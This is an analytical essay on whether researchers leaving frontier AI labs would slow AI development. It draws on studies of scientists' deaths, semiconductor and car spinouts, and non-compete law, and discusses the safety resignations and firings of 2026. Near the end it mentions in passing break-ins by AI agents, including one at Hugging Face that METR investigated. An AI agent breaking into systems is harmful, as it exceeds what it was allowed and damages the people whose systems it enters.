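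The American studies also found no extra harm from having worked in the same place as the person lost. Jaravel and colleagues also followed nearly 14,000 inventors who had worked at the same firm as someone who died but had never invented anything with them. These coworkers did no worse than similar inventors elsewhere, and their patent output rose slightly, perhaps because some of them got the dead person's job or budget. Star scientists' co-authors at the same institution suffered no more than those who worked far away.

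This doesn't mean that the organisation is unharmed. These studies measure the output of the people who remain, but the organisation has also lost whatever the missing person would have produced. Its total loss is

net loss = leavers' output + collaborators' lost output − replacements' output.

German universities suffered badly on this measure because they couldn't fill most of the empty posts quickly. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with bomb damage in the Second World War. A 10% loss of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the effect persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by a quarter as much, and only temporarily. An institution that loses many good people at once and can't replace them can therefore suffer for a long time, even if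 the colleagues who remain work as well as before.

### When the people who leave start a competitor

Studies of law and accounting firms more closely resemble the founding of Anthropic, because the people who left were still working, often for a competitor. Damon Phillips found in 2002 that when lawyers left Silicon Valley firms to start their own, what they took with them helped the new firms survive and made the old ones more likely to fail. Filippo Carlo Wezel and two colleagues reported in 2006 that departures from Dutch accounting firms were most dangerous to the old firm when people left as a group or founded a new firm nearby.

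In 2012 Benjamin Campbell and colleagues used data on American legal services to compare employees who left to start a firm with those who left for an established one. The founders' departures hurt their former employers more, even after the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in quality between the two groups. High earners were less likely to leave, but those who did were more likely to start a firm.

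Evidence from departing lawyers and accountants is weaker than evidence from deaths because they may leave a firm that is already in decline. Comparing those who founded firms with those who joined existing ones helps, since both groups chose to leave. But a badly run firm might be especially likely to drive its best people to start their own, in which case bad management would cause some of the harm blamed on the new competitor.

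Leaving as a group also changes who bears the loss. An inventor's death leaves collaborators without a partner. If a whole team leaves together, fewer of the remaining staff lose a close collaborator, but the old employer loses the entire project and the new one gets a team that already works well. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But former collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and team inventors who did so became more productive.

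Anthropic began with this advantage, because most of the people who had run GPT-3's pretraining experiments moved there together.

### When outsiders move in

A field can do well after losing a leading figure even if that person's collaborators don't. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, some of whom had been ill for a long time. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

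After a star scientist died, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, enough to make up for the whole decline within five years, and the number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by 38%. Most of these researchers had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew less on the star's work.

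Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the star scientists had used their control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them in their own subfields. But after a star died, outsiders were less likely to enter subfields where the star's close collaborators could still influence funding or publication.

Something similar could happen in an AI lab if the departure of a dominant research chief gives other people's ideas a chance. OpenAI developed reasoning models after Amodei and several other influential researchers had left, which fits the pattern, but nobody knows whether those researchers would have hindered or helped the work had they stayed.

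Outsiders can't enter frontier AI as easily, because they need compute to test their ideas at scale. The study cautions against applying its results to fields such as high-energy physics, where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few very large teams. Frontier AI is much more like high-energy physics in this respect than like a typical field of biology.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI labs?

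| What makes a departure more harmful | Does it apply to frontier AI labs? |
|---|---|
| The people who stay worked closely with those who left | Often |
| People leave as a group | Yes for Anthropic's founders; less so for the 2024 exits from OpenAI |
| The leavers found a competitor | Often, but only one of the 20 companies counted earlier reached the frontier |
| The organisation can't replace them | Rarely, since the leading labs hire at least two researchers for each one who leaves |
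| The organisation's main assets leave with them | Mostly not, because the chips, code, trained models and customers stay |

The last two rows are the main reasons to expect departures to harm an AI lab less than a law firm. A law firm consists largely of its lawyers and their client relationships, so a partner who leaves may take a good part of the business. Researchers who leave an AI lab to found a company must still raise billions of dollars for compute before they can threaten the lab.

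Rapid hiring can also make up for much of the loss. Imagine a lab with 1,000 equally productive researchers, 50 of whom leave. Each leaves behind four close collaborators, all different people, whose output falls by 15%. The lab loses the work of

50 + (0.15 × 200) = 80 researchers,

or 8% of its output. If it hires 100 people who are half as productive as the others in their first year, the loss shrinks to 3%. Once the new staff are fully productive, the lab produces more than it did before anyone left.

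The sum would look much worse if the 50 leavers included the few people whose judgement guided everyone else. The studies of deaths and dismissals don't show how much worse, because they measure papers and patents, not the quality of one decision about how to spend most of an organisation's budget. A lab chief who chooses the wrong giant training run can waste the work of hundreds of colleagues, while a biologist's poor choice of experiment mostly affects one laboratory.

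These studies also make it hard to judge how much compute matters. The German evidence suggests that people matter more than buildings and equipment, which counts against the idea that a lab can make up for lost talent by buying more compute. But physicists and chemists in the 1930s could do a lot with modest equipment, and universities could rebuild after the war. A frontier lab with excellent researchers and no chips could barely test its ideas. Nobody has measured how losing a tenth of its staff would affect an AI lab compared with losing a tenth of its compute.

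The finding that seems most likely to apply to AI labs is that a departure hurts close collaborators far more than other colleagues. Safety researchers who leave in the hope of slowing a lab may therefore mainly hurt other safety researchers, who are often their closest collaborators. OpenAI's interpretability and Superalignment teams both fit this pattern.

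## Did spinouts speed up semiconductors and other technology industries?

Spinouts in chips, cars, lasers and disk drives brought out important products that their parent firms had neglected. But nobody has shown that any of these industries progressed faster overall as a result. In chips, the most famous case, spinouts took over much of the market while the technology improved at about the same pace as before.

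### From Shockley to Fairchild to Intel

William Shockley and two other scientists invented the transistor, the tiny switch in every modern chip, at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Under antitrust pressure, AT&T licensed its patents widely and taught other firms the technology at symposia. Newcomers could use the invention without hiring its inventors, as they could with the transformer.

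Shockley later started his own company in what became Silicon Valley. He was an excellent judge of talent but a terrible manager. Shockley gave up on silicon transistors in favour of a device of his own that proved hard to manufacture (Klepper 2007, *Silicon Valley*). In 1957 eight of his employees left to make silicon transistors at a new company, Fairchild Semiconductor.

Shockley's company never succeeded, though it was in trouble before the eight left. Fairchild succeeded immediately. It invented the planar process, a way of making transistors that every chip maker eventually adopted. It also developed the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one piece of silicon, at about the same time as Texas Instruments. By 1966 Fairchild had 13% of the semiconductor market and about 30% of the integrated circuit market.

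Then Fairchild began losing its own people. By 1986 its former employees had founded 24 semiconductor companies, and people who left those companies had founded others. Several of the most successful spinouts developed something that the parent had neglected:

| Spinout | Founded | Parent | What the parent had neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild | 1957 | Shockley | Silicon transistors |
| Amelco and Signetics | 1961 | Fairchild | Integrated circuits |
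| Intel | 1968 | Fairchild | MOS chips, which can hold many more transistors |
| LSI Logic | 1980 | Fairchild | Chips designed for one particular use |
| Linear Technology | 1981 | National Semiconductor | Analog chips, used in amplifiers for example |
| Cypress | 1982 | AMD | CMOS chips, which use very little power |

Fairchild hesitated over integrated circuits because early ones performed worse than circuits made from separate parts, and selling them risked taking business from its own customers. Fairchild led the research on MOS chips but couldn't turn it into products because it kept research and manufacturing apart. This frustrated its head of research, Gordon Moore, who left with Robert Noyce to found Intel.

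Fairchild's share of the market fell as its spinouts grew. The figures below cover firms that sold chips to other companies:

| Company | 1966 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild | 13% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Its spinouts Signetics, National, Intel and AMD | – | 24% | 32% | 32% |
| Texas Instruments | 17% | 20% | 19% | 18% |

In 1987 National, one of the spinouts, bought what was left of Fairchild. Texas Instruments had been just as inventive, but it lost far fewer people to new companies (three known spinouts, though the records outside California are less complete) and kept its market share. The comparison suggests that the departures hurt Fairchild. But Fairchild's owners, who came from outside the industry, also hurt it. They gave managers few stock options and brought in executives who knew little about chips. Those decisions drove people out and would have damaged the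 company even if nobody had left.

Fairchild's famous spinouts aren't typical either. The Computer History Museum notes that many Fairchild spinouts failed because of weak products, bad timing or poor management.

### Did chips improve any faster?

Spinouts can increase the number of firms, increase the number of new products, or make a technology improve faster. Silicon Valley's history is good evidence for the first two effects. More than 100 firms entered the semiconductor industry there between 1957 and 1986, nearly all of them spinouts, and they widened the range of chips on sale.

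Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, argues that the spinouts did more than take Fairchild's business, because four of them together held 32% of the market in 1980 and Fairchild had never held more than 13%. This is a good argument about Fairchild and Silicon Valley, but it provides little evidence about progress, because market shares add up to 100% however fast the industry advances. Most of the spinouts' gains came at the expense of older electronics firms, many of which had made vacuum tubes. The shares also exclude IBM, which made chips for its own computers and produced more of them in the 1970s and 1980s than any firm in the table.

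The time it takes for the number of components on a chip to double is a better measure of speed. In 1965, while still at Fairchild, Moore observed that the number had been doubling about every year. That pace roughly held for a decade, even though 49 more firms entered in Silicon Valley between 1967 and 1975. If new competitors had sped up the technology, the doubling time should have become shorter. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years.

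The spinouts may still have made a difference. If each doubling was harder than the last, the pace might have dropped sooner without Intel and the others. Counting components also misses progress in the form of new kinds of product. But there is no sign of an acceleration like the one in AI models in 2024.

Some evidence suggests that spinouts sped up particular products. After the spinouts Signetics and Amelco showed that integrated circuits would sell, Fairchild responded with its own innovations and won a large part of that market. Intel's MOS memory chips opened another market, which many firms then entered. Without the spinouts, these products would probably have arrived later, though nobody knows by how much. Texas Instruments was also making integrated circuits, so the delay might have been short.

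### Cars, lasers and disk drives

Economists have traced the origins of nearly every firm that entered several other American industries:

| Industry | Entrants | Spinouts | How the spinouts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 1895–1966 | 725 | 145 | Made most of the leading cars by the 1910s |
| Lasers, 1961–1994 | 465 with known origins | 69 | Included the two largest firms |
| Disk drives, 1977–1997 | 153 | About 40 | Pioneered all five new, smaller designs |

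The figures for lasers and disk drives come from *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), which reviews research by several groups. In all three industries, spinouts survived longer than most other new firms. Established companies that moved in from related industries often did about as well, so experience seems to matter more than being a spinout.

Detroit's early history closely resembles Silicon Valley's. Olds Motor Works, the first great car maker there, had 26% of the national market in 1905. Its founder, Ransom Olds, had left in 1904 after a dispute with his main shareholder over production defects, and several employees later left because the company wouldn't back a new, smaller car. By 1910 the company was no longer among the leading firms. Henry Ford started his company after investors at Cadillac, which he had also founded, lost patience with him.

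Between 1902 and 1925, thirteen of the leading car spinouts introduced most of the major innovations that didn't come from Ford or General Motors. That is strong evidence that spinouts increased innovation, but the industry didn't need many firms to keep growing. The number of car makers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941, while output grew enormously.

The best evidence that spinouts sped up a technology comes from disk drives. The management scholar Clayton Christensen interviewed more than 60 executives and found that leading firms had built prototypes of smaller drives, then shelved them because their existing customers weren't interested. Frustrated engineers left and brought the smaller drives to market themselves. Since the parent firms already had working prototypes, the delay came from a business decision rather than a technical obstacle, and the spinouts ended that delay.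 However, a later study by Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found that more experienced firms were generally more likely to enter the new markets, so some of them might have launched the smaller drives before long anyway.

In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) found that disk-drive firms strong in both technology and pioneering new markets produced fewer spinouts than firms strong in only one. This pattern fits Fairchild, which led MOS research but didn't sell the chips, and Google, which built LaMDA but wouldn't release it.

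Good technology also seems to pass from parent to spinout. Agarwal and her co-authors found that firms with better drives had spinouts with better drives. But April Franco and Darren Filson found in 2006 that spinouts from technically stronger parents in the same industry did not survive longer, as Klepper and Thompson point out in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009).

The parent firm mattered more in integrated circuits. Klepper found that spinouts of the 20 largest chip firms were 84% less likely than other entrants to leave the industry in a given year. This probably overstates their advantage, because he could identify such spinouts only among firms that had grown fairly large. Even so, a company founded by people from OpenAI or DeepMind probably has a better chance than one founded by outsiders. But only one of the 20 AI companies counted earlier has reached the frontier.

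### Why disagreements produce new companies

Klepper and Thompson argue that the most successful spinouts usually pursued ideas that the employer knew about and had turned down. Some economists think employees start companies to exploit what they learned at work, and others think employees hide a valuable discovery from their employer, but Klepper and Thompson argue that neither explanation fits these spinouts.

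Their model treats a firm's strategy as a number, x, and the unknown best strategy as another number, θ. The further the firm is from the best strategy, the less it is worth:

value = A − (θ − x)²,

where A is the most the firm could be worth. Each manager forms an estimate, m, of the best strategy. A manager who started a new firm could set its strategy to m, but would have to pay the cost of starting it, k. So the manager leaves when

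(m − x)² ≥ k.

Suppose a lab's strategy is at 3 on a scale of caution and one of its leaders thinks it should be at 6. Squaring the difference gives a disagreement of 9. If the difficulty of starting a company is 16 in the same units, the leader stays and keeps arguing. If eager investors reduce that difficulty to 9, the same disagreement is enough for the leader to leave. By this reasoning, the recent surge of investment in new AI labs should produce more spinouts even if people inside the old ones disagree no more than before.

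In the model, reasonable managers who share all their evidence can still disagree because one is better informed than the others, who don't realise it. They give everyone's opinion the same weight, while the better-informed manager gives his own more. A new firm has little evidence to disagree about. Opinions diverge as evidence accumulates, then converge much later, when there is enough for everyone to reach the same answer. This rise and fall in disagreement would explain why firms in cars, lasers and chips were most likely to produce spinouts at about 14 or 15 years old.

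The evidence for the theory comes largely from histories of successful firms and from founders' testimony. Founders may prefer to say they left over an idea rather than money or status. Even in the published accounts, disagreement over technology played a part in only six of the 13 leading Silicon Valley spinouts. Another six came from conflicts with management or over stock options, and one from personal tensions. Anthropic's founders had similarly mixed motives. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety, but also about credit and control.

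The theory implies that people who leave a lab over the same safety concern could have opposite effects on the race. Those who think their lab is building AI in the wrong way have a reason to start a competitor that builds it differently, while those who think nobody should be building it do not. Jacob Coxon, who left the industry altogether, is closer to the second group.

A spinout can also continue work that its parent is giving up. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, developed a model of such cases. When Xerox abandoned one type of laser, for example, some of its technical staff founded Omnichrome to keep making it. Safety researchers whose lab closes their team are in a similar position, but they may find it harder to build a business because research on controlling future AI has few customers today.

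Fairchild's response to Signetics and Amelco is a more hopeful precedent. Fairchild put more effort into integrated circuits because these spinouts had shown that the circuits would sell. Other parents may also take a neglected idea more seriously after a competitor succeeds with it. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, which might be an example. But a safety measure that only adds costs gives competitors much less reason to follow.

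### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining or starting a competitor for a set period after they leave. Some places enforce these clauses and others don't, so researchers can compare places where leaving to compete is easy with places where it is hard.

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, used this difference to explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced noncompete clauses and California didn't, so Californian engineers could move freely between firms and take what they knew with them. Michigan didn't enforce them either when Detroit's car industry was taking shape. But California and Massachusetts differ in many other ways. For example, Silicon Valley had Fairchild, and once a few spinouts had succeeded, investors and employees had an example to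 follow.

Michigan provided a cleaner test in 1985, when a new antitrust law accidentally repealed its ban on enforcing non-competes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared how often inventors changed employers before and after the law, in Michigan and in states that still didn't enforce the clauses. Enforcement made Michigan's inventors less likely to change employers. Legislators hadn't intended the change, so they probably weren't responding to a job market trend that would explain the result. Michigan also lost inventors, especially those who did the most influential work, to states without enforcement.

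The change also seems to have affected what people worked on. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industries and earned less when they did, probably because their skills were less useful in the new field. Fewer of them moved into new types of jobs. These findings relate more directly to technological change than a count of job moves does, but they don't show how fast any technology improved.

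Research on new firms reached a similar conclusion. Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson found in 2003 that when a biotechnology company was sold or listed on the stock market, more startups appeared nearby, but only in states that restricted non-competes. Weaker enforcement may also discourage employers from investing in research and training, because their staff can take the results to a competitor. Jessica Jeffers later found that when American states strengthened enforcement, established firms that relied on skilled workers invested more, but fewer new firms started. Whether technology advances faster with more startups or with more investment by existing firms probably depends on the industry. Investment by existing firms may matter more in frontier AI than it did in early chip making, because one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

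OpenAI couldn't have relied on a non-compete to stop Anthropic's founders, since both companies are in California. Google DeepMind, based in London, can use non-competes. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that the lab's paid bans on joining competitors apply particularly to people working on Gemini. Google defended the clauses as standard.

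These clauses seem to delay researchers rather than stop them, since DeepMind's former staff have founded more of the new AI labs than people from any other frontier lab. A year's delay still matters when the frontier moves as far in a year as it has recently. The delay also helps anyone who wants AI to slow down, because a researcher on paid leave does less to advance it than one who goes straight to a competitor.

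That delay may soon disappear. On 9 October 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law to prevent non-competes from blocking startups that want to hire (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). The government says it wants to stop the clauses from being a "drag on innovation" (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The American evidence suggests such a law would lead to more job moves and more new companies. The law would also let DeepMind's researchers take what they know to other frontier labs sooner, which could speed up AI development even if none of the new companies succeeded.

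## What would a mass departure have to look like to slow AI development?

The largest threatened exit from a frontier lab came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees said they might follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. Departures on that scale could noticeably slow AI development, but only if they happened at all the leading labs at about the same time and the people who left stopped building frontier models. The safety resignations of 2026 fell far short of this.

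### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Three days later, Microsoft said it would hire him and Greg Brockman to run a new research group. That same day, OpenAI's staff wrote to the board, threatening to resign and join the group unless the board reinstated both men and then stepped down. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to Altman's return.

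The board had the legal authority to refuse. It would have kept the code and the trained models but would have had almost nobody to work on them, and no lab can replace 700 people in a month. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. The staff also had a financial motive, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

Carrying out the threat would probably have moved the work to Microsoft instead of stopping it. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use its technology. The move might have delayed the work by weeks or months, and some people would have gone to other labs. According to the letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. But destroying OpenAI would have done little to make AI safer if its former staff did the same work at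 Microsoft.

Employees who want to slow AI can't make this threat as easily. Taking an equivalent job at a competitor would defeat their purpose, so they would have to give up some of the highest salaries in the world.

### How much does losing researchers slow a lab?

A simple model gives a feel for the sizes involved. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the pace of a lab's progress varies with its research labour to the power 0.3. If the people who leave did a share s of the valuable research, then

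new pace / old pace = (1 − s)^0.3.

The power is well below one because the lab can give the leavers' chips to the people who stay, and it drops its least promising experiments first. If the leavers did 10% of the valuable research, the lab runs about 3% slower and loses 11 days of progress a year. If they did 30%, it runs about 10% slower and loses 37 days. At the frontier's recent pace, 37 days amounts to about 1.4 points on the ECI, too little to detect reliably in one model's score.

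Halving the pace would take the loss of 90% of the lab's research labour. That result depends heavily on how well compute can replace researchers, which a slightly more general formula makes explicit:

pace = (0.3 L^r + 0.7 K^r)^(1/r).

L is research labour and K is compute, both measured relative to what the lab had before the departure. The number r sets how easily one replaces the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, as r approaches 0 the formula turns into the simple model, and a large negative r means that extra compute can't make up for missing people at all. With compute unchanged, the lab loses this much progress in a year:

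| How well compute replaces researchers | 10% of research lost | 30% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (r = 1) | 11 days | 33 days | 99 days |
| Fairly well (r near 0) | 11 days | 37 days | 182 days |
| Poorly (r = −1) | 12 days | 42 days | 266 days |
| Not at all | 37 days | 110 days | 329 days |

The answer for a small departure is about the same in every row except the last. For a huge departure, it ranges from about three months to almost the whole year.

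The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but got two contradictory answers, so the published evidence doesn't settle the question. In their basic version, compute and researchers were good substitutes, which points to the upper rows. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, which points to the bottom row.

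The bottom row also assumes that the lab is short of people. If its researchers are already waiting for chips, losing a few of them might barely slow it down. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, which fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of people. But it reached that conclusion by comparing labs with very different amounts of compute, and none of those labs had just lost a third of its researchers.

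### How many people is that?

Far fewer than 10% of researchers may produce 10% of the valuable research. On the forum LessWrong, Coelho asked roughly how many of the best technical researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI for a year, if the labs could hire replacements. Coelho suggested assuming about 10,000 researchers, with 20% of them doing 80% of the work.

Under those assumptions, and if the same pattern holds among the very best, the top 100 people do about half of all the research. Losing them would slow progress by about 20% in the simple model, before counting any replacements. Halving the pace would require about 4,700 of the best researchers, nearly half of the total, to quit.

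The number of employees who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI is a more realistic figure for a mass departure, although the signers did not threaten to leave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that more than 1,300 had signed by September. If they all quit, the industry would lose about 15 days of progress a year assuming they were average researchers among Coelho's 10,000, or about 125 days assuming they were the best 1,300. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since some signers don't do research and no petition attracts only the best people.

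### Why the real delay would be smaller

These figures exclude new hires. The leading labs hire at least two researchers for each one who leaves, so an ordinary departure leaves only a brief gap. If new people make up two thirds of the lost work within the year, losing 30% of a lab's research sets the lab back 11 days instead of 37. A walkout across the industry would be harder to repair because labs hire many of their senior researchers from one another, so filling a gap at one depleted lab would often open one at another.

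Researchers who leave one lab can cancel the delay by joining another. Suppose two labs are equally large and researchers who did 10% of the first lab's work move to the second. The first lab loses 11 days a year and the second gains almost 11. A researcher who moves to an evaluation group, a government or a university adds little to any frontier lab's pace. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes such a move, to METR. Founding a company falls somewhere between these two cases, though the new company can eventually add far more to the race than the old lab lost.

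A delay to the leading lab holds back the frontier only until the second lab reaches the same point, and recent leads have been about three to seven weeks. If the leader is three weeks ahead and loses 37 days, the frontier is delayed by 21 days, and the other 16 only put the leader behind the second lab.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work completely, the frontier might not stall for long. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four and a half months behind the record when it came out in July 2026. If Moonshot kept up its pace, the frontier would start moving again after roughly that long. But Moonshot might slow down, because labs that follow the leaders copy their methods and train on their models' answers, and they would have nothing new to copy. The delay could therefore be a good deal longer, though nobody has measured how much these labs depend on the leaders.

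### Bengio's call and the case for staying

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" to think honestly about whether they want to take part in work that may be bringing humanity close to disaster. He wrote that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He rejected the argument that one country or company must build self-improving AI first because its competitors would be worse, and he did not expect enough regulation in time. He hoped some lab researchers would join LawZero, a non-profit to whose work Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

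Bengio says that safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If that is right, safety researchers slow a lab when they insist on another month of testing and speed it up when they fix a problem that was blocking a release. A lab that loses them might have to delay its next model or might release it with less testing, depending on how strictly the lab follows its own rules.

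Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, accepts that this is a fair question for someone choosing a research topic, but sees it as no reason to refuse a job or resign. He makes the usual argument that an equally good engineer who doesn't care about the danger would take the post. That argument is weaker when many people leave together, and Halberstadt himself says that resigning in coordination with colleagues would have much more influence than never taking the job. He recommends that people state publicly, before they start, what would make them leave.

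In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) makes a more strategic case against quitting. SURA, his coinage, stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies and employees who take the danger seriously must stop at once, whatever others do. Alexander supports working for a global pause, but thinks the world also needs a fallback in case none comes. In that fallback, the most careful companies would be in the lead, stop together shortly before AI becomes too dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. He argues that telling their safety-minded staff to quit would ruin that plan for only a tiny improvement in the chance of a pause.

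The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause may well not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that quitting does much harm to the fallback. He thinks someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resigning while raising the alarm plainly works. Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that a plan for the good companies to race ahead is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race, and that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

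The record of departures bears on only part of this dispute. It supports Alexander and Halberstadt's doubt that a few resignations would slow anyone. But the short leads are a problem for Alexander's fallback too, much as CA23 says they are for Anthropic's strategy. A careful leader would have more time if its closest competitors stopped with it, because then only their joint lead over everyone else would matter.

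### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Of all the people who left over safety in 2026, Jacob Coxon had worked most directly on making models more capable. He spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning that September. Still, if he was one of 1,000 equally productive researchers, the loss under the simple model is less than three hours of progress a year. If he did ten times as much as the average researcher, the loss is about a day a year.

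David Robinson's exit is even less likely to have slowed research. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Losing him could have delayed a report, and perhaps a release that depended on one, but not the training of a model.

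OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

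The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't explain the violations more specifically, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

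The dismissal of Korbak and Balesni is unlikely to have slowed OpenAI. Korbak dealt with outside investigators, and Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. If that work would have led OpenAI to rule out some training methods, losing it could even speed up development slightly. The main concern in the letter is that the remaining staff will be more afraid to disagree, which would weaken one of the few things inside the company that can slow development.

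Coxon's resignation had a much larger effect on public attention. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the news reached the top of the Wall Street Journal's homepage and that dozens of politicians around the world called for new AI safety rules. If any of those rules pass and slow the labs, his departure will have mattered far more than the hours of research Anthropic lost. His share of the credit would be hard to determine, because the break-ins by AI agents that summer had already alarmed people.

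People who stayed would also deserve some of the credit. Researchers had quit AI labs with similar warnings before, but Nolan points out that this time current employees backed up what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees are more concerned.
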